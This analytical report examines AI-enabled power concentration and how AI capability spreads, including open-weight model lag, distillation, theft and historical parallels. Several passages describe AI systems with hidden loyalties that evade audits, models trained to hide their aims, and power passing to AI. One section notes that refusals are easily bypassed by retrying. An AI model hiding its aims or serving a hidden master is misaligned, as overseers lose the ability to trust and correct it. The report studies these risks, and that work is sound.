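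Drago and Laine argue that firms would come to need fewer people in stages. They imagine a company in 2030 that can use an AI system to do a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The company first hires fewer graduates, then stops hiring them, and lays off junior staff in the next downturn. As the systems improve, it lays off managers too. Firms that are slower to replace staff lose business to their competitors. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical managers could slow this down, and they expect office work in large companies to be automated first.

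Hadshar suggests that if manual work is harder to automate, manual workers may become more valuable for a time and could use their extra bargaining power to strengthen institutions before they lose it.

Elected bodies could continue to exist but lose control. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to take away anyone's vote. In her scenario, parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer voters the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Most voters accept this because they are getting richer.

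Legislators who want to intervene might not be able to, because they may learn about decisions too late or not understand them. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Hadshar thinks events may move so fast that judges and journalists will need AI to follow them, and will then depend on systems that someone else has trained to understand what is happening.

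A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, and Hadshar expects some redistribution of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only shift the problem, because citizens would depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes. People could live comfortably but have no bargaining power with the government.

These accounts differ over who ends up in charge. Hadshar focuses on small groups of people, some of whom seek power deliberately. Drago and Laine focus on states and companies that respond to new incentives. Kulveit and colleagues think power may pass to AI systems, as organisations that delegate more decisions to AI outcompete the rest. Hadshar considers the line between human and AI rulers fairly arbitrary, because much the same forces could lead to either.

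The difference matters more for remedies. Drago and Laine want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people, protect society against AI catastrophes and make institutions more democratic. Wider ownership would help if the danger is that too few people own AI, but it would help less if competition rewards people for handing decisions to machines. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop that process. They see limits on AI's autonomy mostly as a way to gain time, since countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. Audits for hidden loyalties would also do little to stop it, because people can gradually hand over decisions even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

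### Would the existing checks hold?

Competition between developers is one reason to doubt Premise 2. If several companies have similar models, customers can switch, and a government can ask one company's experts about another's product. This weakens both exclusive access and hidden loyalties. Competition does much less to stop a head of state who buys loyal systems from several suppliers, unless they all refuse. Hadshar adds that the executives of several evenly matched companies could still form a very small ruling group. On the gradual route, competition makes matters worse because it pushes firms to replace people.

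States also have armies, courts and the power to tax, so a company that tried to rule would face a stronger opponent. Forethought describes a company that secretly builds its own robot army, but Hadshar says this would require a very large and sudden acceleration in AI progress. A head of state doesn't face this obstacle because he or she already commands an army. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to companies than to governments, which the law restrains only while people are willing to enforce it.

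Governments may also care more about leading in AI than about restraining those who control it. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". The remark shows that a powerful leader believes AI brings power, though he could be wrong.

Almost nobody wants to lose political power, and people may fight to keep it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* include only the feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest and political conflict, which have redirected other technologies and could interrupt or reverse this loss of power too. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence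 politics and public opinion. Hadshar adds that worries about war or jobs may distract people, and that secrecy could make a permanent loss of power look like ordinary corruption.

There is some evidence of resistance. Sinha reports that AI safety dominated public debate in the month of Trump's speech, after a security incident and an Anthropic researcher's resignation. But Sinha also counts at least one such wave of alarm every year since 2023, which shows that people react to AI but not that their alarm acts as a lasting check.

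Another objection is that institutions adopt new technology slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of the three made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a normal technology like electricity or the internet.

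Their evidence includes a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. This suggests that AI cannot yet replace people in open-ended research. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, exclusive access will be brief or limited to a few capabilities.

Hadshar accepts that armies often buy technology slowly, but this makes her more worried. An army that has barely used AI will have little practice at vetting it, and may rush to deploy it when a war threatens. The Manhattan Project, for example, took only four or five years. Slow adoption protects most where power depends on wide use of AI, as it does with loyal armies and the replacement of workers. It protects less against exclusive access, because a developer can use its own newest model immediately.

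Kapoor and colleagues call institutions a source of stability but also want serious reforms. On the need for reform, they are closer to Forethought than their disagreement about speed suggests.

Much of Premise 2 is still a forecast. The table sets what has happened by late 2026 beside what the argument still needs.

| Step | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A few people control the strongest systems | Anthropic chose who could use Mythos | A small group keeps far stronger systems to itself for long enough to use them against others |
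| AI replaces people who could refuse | AI does part of the leading developers' research | AI replaces most soldiers, officials and workers |
| AI serves a hidden master | Researchers have trained models to hide their aims | A hidden loyalty gets past auditors and into an army or ministry |
| Governments need their citizens less | Some states that live on oil give their citizens little say | AI revenue has the same effect in established democracies |
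| The public does not stop it | Public alarm about AI has flared up repeatedly since 2023 | People notice the loss of power too late, or accept money in exchange |

The observations support the weaker claim that control of AI lets some people decide who gets an important tool and when. The forecasts would have to come true before that control gave anyone power that others could not resist.

### How experts rank the risk

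*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, including power centralisation. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other experts' answers and reasons. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Except when naming their main concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163.

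For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A global collapse of democracy counted as catastrophic, as did more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Assuming governments and organisations added no new safeguards, the experts gave power centralisation a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, which ranked it fourth, 0.02 points behind the three risks above it. They put its probability of causing catastrophic harm at 18% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, they lowered that probability to 11%. When separately asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

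These figures are not estimates of the probability of a coup, because the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could have given it a high score while thinking mainly of monopoly profits or inequality. Some participants volunteered, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to do so. The researchers also point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that there is no historical record for checking estimates about power centralisation. The results are better evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously than that its probability is close to 18%.

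The experts expected safeguards to reduce the probability of catastrophe by about seven percentage points for power centralisation, compared with about ten for dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers could not tell whether the risk from power centralisation was harder to reduce or had just been lower to begin with. One participant thought it was unusually hard to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and that would be hard to reverse with technical measures alone.

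## How AI capability spreads to others

A developer's lead in any one capability tends not to last, because reproducing that capability gets cheaper every year. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to introduce a simple mathematical model of how capabilities spread and how the leader can stay ahead as they do.

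### The access effect and the performance effect

The model gives an AI system's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on compute for training. The function f_h turns that money into a number of operations, which depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a turns the operations into performance, which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Practical capabilities, such as programming, grow out of performance but can appear more abruptly.

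AI chips and algorithms both improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing speed a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet every nine months.

As a result, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the *performance effect*. They imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with capability X. As costs fall, the large developer can train one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

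The leader stays ahead because an improvement that lets a trailing company train last year's best model usually also lets the leader train a better one. In the theoretical model, this holds even if everyone learns of each improvement at once and nobody raises their spending. In practice, leaders have also benefited from increasing their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep many of their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips.

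The leading developer loses its lead if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better than a poor one. A ceiling can also be practical, since an app that only has to recognise ten spoken commands gains nothing from a better speech model once it recognises all ten. The performance effect then does little for the leader, while the access effect continues to help everyone else.

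Even then, a company may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient. A small lead can also remain valuable when people use AI against one another. In financial trading, for example, being slightly faster than a competitor can be enough to win.

Large developers may not reach every capability first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about a thousandth as many operations to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but think specialised biological tools could be an exception.

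### How long a follower has to wait

A short formula turns the access effect into a waiting time. Suppose a leader spends L on training and reaches a new level of capability, and that the cost of reaching this level then falls by a factor g each year. After t years it costs L/g^t. A follower with a budget of F can afford it once L/g^t has fallen to F, which happens when

t = ln(L/F) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the leader spends $1 billion and g is 3, a follower with $100 million waits 2.1 years and one with $10 million waits 4.2 years. Having a hundredth of the leader's budget instead of a tenth therefore only doubles the wait.

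The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays the same. If the budget grows by a factor s each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) + ln(s). A $100 million follower that doubles its budget every year would wait 1.3 years instead of 2.1. Further spending by the leader doesn't lengthen this wait, but it affects how far ahead the leader will be when the wait ends.

The value of g is very uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a yearly improvement of about 1.3 times for hardware and 3 times for software, which together make g roughly 4. The software figure comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023. It fits at least one case from that time. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which implies a g of about 3.2.

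More recent estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that among models from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the analysis combined the levels. It forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median factor of about 10 a year but called its method "quite unreliable" because individual estimates ranged from 2 to 400. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and also estimated about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

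The table applies the formula to several of these software estimates, each multiplied by 1.3 for better hardware.

| Yearly software improvement | g including hardware | Wait with a tenth of the leader's budget | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.9 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 times | 26 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
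| 60 times | 78 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which leaves researchers with only a handful of models to compare. Compute also doesn't get steadily cheaper for buyers. Chip rents rose in early 2026, which made compute more expensive for a time.

A deeper problem is that small developers may benefit less from software gains than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that reduce compute needs by a larger factor in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho cites a comparison in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small training run, but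 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If this pattern continues at larger scales, using a single g for everyone underestimates how long small developers must wait. However, the experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide the best evidence of how fast AI capability spreads, because outsiders can test them and their release dates are public. Epoch AI and two government bodies have measured how far these models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has some of the newest figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*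 the same month. Lyptus Research studied AI's offensive hacking skills, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Source | Date | Capability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
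| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. By this measure, an open-weight model could count as level even if it scored slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. A rough check gives about seven months, since open-weight models trailed by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index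 and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The increase from three to four months is weak evidence of a widening gap. The October figure was an average over almost three years, including a period in 2024 when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model. The October estimate's 90% interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes the later result, and Epoch AI had also changed how it calculated the lag.

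### AISI's hacking tests

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In one set of tests, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

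In the other tests, models had to attack simulated networks from start to finish without help. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break through. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then.

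AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved. An attacker who doesn't need the best model can therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

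In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. It is unclear whether the lag has continued to shrink. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests and a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

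All these figures show how long ago the frontier was at the level open-weight models have now matched, not how long those models will take to match the current frontier. AISI warns that its results do not predict when open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Expectations about the next few months can also become outdated quickly. Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei may still have been right, because a model can do well on those benchmarks but be behind in the most dangerous kinds of hacking.

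### Why the true lag may be longer

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers probably work harder to raise public scores. A developer can train a model on the published questions, or very similar ones, without making it equally good at other work.

CAISI's results show how large the difference can be. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so practice on public questions may not explain the whole difference. A faulty set-up is a less likely explanation, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

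Easy tests can also hide a gap between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, leaving almost no room for the better model to show its advantage. Rankings can differ even between tests in the same field. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on a test of exploiting them.

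Unreleased models are another reason to think the lag is longer, because the published comparisons measure it from a closed model's release. If the developer had already used the model internally for three months, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. A withheld model may also have too few public scores to appear in Epoch AI's index. Developers of open-weight models can hold models back too, but Epoch AI expects its figures to understate the gap overall.

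### Distillation, copied ideas and theft

Even a lag of six or seven months is shorter than we would expect from the developers' budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. With a tenfold difference in budgets and a g of 13, the formula gives a lag of about 11 months. The follower would need about 22% of the leader's budget for a lag of seven months, and 43% for a lag of four. Growing budgets may explain part of the difference. Without that growth, followers would need shortcuts worth two to four times their own compute.

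*Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's finished solutions, is probably the most valuable shortcut. It takes far less compute than training a model to find those solutions by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The savings are smaller if the new model has to be good at many things. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 73% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 80%. A version with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That is about the size of the shortcut the formula requires, although the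 match could be a coincidence. Some of the higher estimates of g already include gains from distillation, so adding distillation to those estimates would count the gains twice.

The most detailed accusations come from American developers and agencies, who have an interest in stopping the practice. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Ho thinks MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

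In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of companies accused of industrial-scale distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development and describes how they use intermediaries to get around American developers' geographical restrictions.

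Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed to the catching up. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation played at most a small part in Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and training. The number of exchanges shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but not how much worse the resulting models would have been without it.

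Distillation does not replace the trial-and-error training that a model needs to reason well across many kinds of task. A follower also needs access to a model to distil it, so restricting a model to prevent misuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos, also makes it harder to copy.

Followers can also *copy ideas*. Once they know that something is possible, they know where to put their effort. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several developers built their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

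Frontier developers now publish little about their methods, so much of this knowledge spreads through *staff who change employers*. Pilz and colleagues considered this the main way efficiency improvements spread. Ho doubts that it helps followers much more than leaders. Researchers move in both directions, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The leaders can also read what open-weight developers publish. Even a follower that learns a new method immediately needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing.

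*Theft* of a model's weights would give the thief its full capability at once, without paying for training or settling for an imperfect copy. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and large terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief would have good reason to keep the weights secret, so theft could spread a capability without showing up in any comparison of released models. The measured lags are therefore an unreliable guide to what a hostile state can do.

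### Open release and why it cannot be undone

Most people and companies don't need a training budget to use capable AI, because other developers publish their models' weights. A company that could never afford to train GLM-5.2 could run it the day Z.ai released it. Individuals can get older capabilities by running smaller open-weight models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

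The spread of AI capability through open-weight models depends on the decisions of a few developers, who sometimes change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Ho reports that Meta has since moved towards keeping its best models closed, and that Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu, by contrast, moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the leading open developers all stopped releasing weights, anyone else who wanted to run a new model independently would have to train or steal one.

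The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, add safeguards, or withdraw the model. AISI writes that openly releasing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the weights, share them, and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards that come with the weights, and users can often reverse it easily. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by trying again a few times.

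The same permanence also helps honest users. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study the inner workings of such models, and AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research.

Mistakes do more harm, however, when a release can't be reversed. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover all of a model's dangerous capabilities before many people have access to it. By then, the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and help them prepare.

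A developer can at least delay a model's wider release. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, who could look for flaws in their own systems before others had the model. By October, Epoch AI listed it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Later that month, the group reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can deliver fixes faster, but they cannot take the model away from anyone who has downloaded it.

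## Who keeps control after a technology spreads

After Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, anyone with enough chips could run the model, but only Z.ai could decide whether to publish a better one. People who have a technology do not necessarily control it. Premise 3, that a capability is beyond any check once it has spread, may hold for the copies people already have but not for the chips, services and new versions they will want next. Three theories about earlier technologies differ on who has the advantage once many people can get the same technology. Strong encryption is a contrasting case, because governments largely lost control of it in the 1990s.

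### The navy that invented the aircraft carrier

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state can benefit from a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the equipment and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate. The inventor may have the money but not armed forces that can make those changes.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, so it valued carriers mainly because their aircraft could spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that this use of carriers was hard to copy even after everyone understood it. The Soviet Union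 tried for decades and failed. When he wrote, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

Most countries never tried to build aircraft carriers. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that they much preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers. Money is not always the main obstacle. Al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing, which is cheap, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz argues that this was because the older groups found it harder to change.

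Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, object that he used a terrorist group's age to indicate how flexible it was. They think its size would be a better guide. The dispute matters for AI because the leading developers are young but already large, so the two measures could give opposite predictions about them.

In 2018 Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and described two ways military AI could develop. If it grew out of commercial products, armed forces around the world would get it quickly and the first to use it would have only a short lead. If it came from purely military research, or if only the richest countries and companies could afford the computing power, the lead would last longer. Companies have since driven most of the progress, as in the first case. But a capability developed commercially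 may not spread quickly, because the company can withhold it, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Horowitz also expects armed forces to accept AI most readily where it threatens nobody's status. This was true of Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, but not of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from aircraft carriers and land on them by itself. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the military's failure to fund the X-47B. The same resistance could delay the adoption of the fully automated armies that worry Forethought, though a war might end that resistance.

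### Inventing a technology and using it widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, focuses more on whole economies than on armies. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as arguing that countries rise by adopting general-purpose technologies across many industries, not by dominating a few leading ones. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have a great many uses.

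A technology can add more to an economy when it is used across many industries than when it transforms one. If a country uses a technology to double the output of an industry that makes up 3% of its economy, the economy grows by 3%. If another country uses it to raise output by 10% in industries that make up 60% of its economy, the economy grows by 6%.

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries, and dominated the trade in synthetic dyes. But American firms were better at spreading the use of machine tools, which shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. They carried these methods from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding gives much of the credit to the country's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could apply the methods across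 many factories. The United States also had a large home market and plentiful raw materials, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of engineering skills.

Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, which introduces an interview with him, notes his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most commentators assume.

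Even in the United States, AI adoption has a long way to go. A quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%, so it must be well below a quarter in many other industries. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

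These figures count users but don't measure how much their work has changed. A company may be counted even if only one employee uses a chatbot, and only to edit letters. The figures also can't show which country is ahead, because the first two surveys cover only the United States. But they do suggest that most of the economic advantage Ding describes is still available to whoever adopts AI well.

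The best open-weight models are now Chinese, but an American insurer or a Brazilian hospital can adopt them as freely as a company in Shanghai. If Ding is right, China could lead in open-weight models and still benefit less than a country that uses them in more industries. But his theory is about growth over decades, so it is a poor guide to hacking, where a single capable attacker can do great harm before most companies have adopted the technology.

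### Whoever runs the hub

Wide use can also make people dependent. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied the networks that carry the world's money and information. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect where most others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs suitable laws and agencies.

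Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative that banks created in the 1970s to send one another payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks wanted a faster and safer replacement for the telegram and did not set out to build an instrument of foreign policy.

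In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. This was much harder to resist, partly because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury could then trace payments between other countries even when no American bank was involved.

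The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when a US Senate committee threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it continued to serve Iranian banks, and the European Union prohibited it from serving those on a blacklist. SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, disconnected them. Iran still had banks, computers and trained staff, but its central bank could no longer use the international payment system. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in negotiations over its nuclear programme.

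Legal power over a hub is not always enough. The United States collected enormous amounts of intelligence from internet companies but rarely made them cut anyone off, because it had few legal tools to do so and believed an open internet served its interests. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub to seize because there are enough sellers that a buyer can usually find another.

Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to escape it. When the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think the greatest risk to American power comes from allies, since Europeans are most likely to be able to set up rival hubs.

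Their theory implies that control over AI will remain strongest where a few providers serve many people, as with closed models, large cloud companies and the most advanced chips. It should be weakest over models that people can run without anyone's permission.

### How governments lost control of encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and in the 1990s it was easy to run without anyone's permission. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, so the limit determined whether intelligence agencies could read foreigners' messages.

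In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years over whether this broke US export rules, but brought no charges. The rules allowed people to send printed books abroad, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and turned them back into working software.

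The US government also tried to keep access to encrypted telephone calls. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let the authorities recover the key. Each call would include a field that identified the key and a 16-bit checksum to verify that field. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could find a false field that passed the check after about 65,000 random tries on average. The call would stay encrypted, but the authorities could not recover its key. Few people bought the chip, and foreign firms were already selling strong encryption. In 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on exporting consumer encryption products.

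The authorities lost control of the encryption program because the mathematics was public, the program was short, and it ran entirely on a home computer. But they could still get much of the information that encryption might have protected, because people moved their messages and documents to the services of a few American companies, which could usually read what they stored. Farrell and Newman describe how the US government used its legal powers to demand foreigners' data from these companies, and also copied data as it moved between Google's data centres.

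As with PGP, nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. But the largest models need a cluster of specialised chips, which governments can control. These models also become outdated faster than ciphers. A good cipher still protects a message when other people have better ones, but a model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to a defender once attackers have a better model. The encryption case is therefore a better guide to small models that run on a home computer than to models near the frontier.

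### Three users and their suppliers

How much control a user has depends on what the user rents. The table compares three organisations that all use capable AI.

| Question | Rents a closed model | Runs an open-weight model on rented chips | Runs an open-weight model on its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The developer, and perhaps the cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud company sees how much compute the customer uses, and may be able to inspect the content | Only the user, unless the model connects to outside services |
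| Who can change the model? | The developer | The user | The user |
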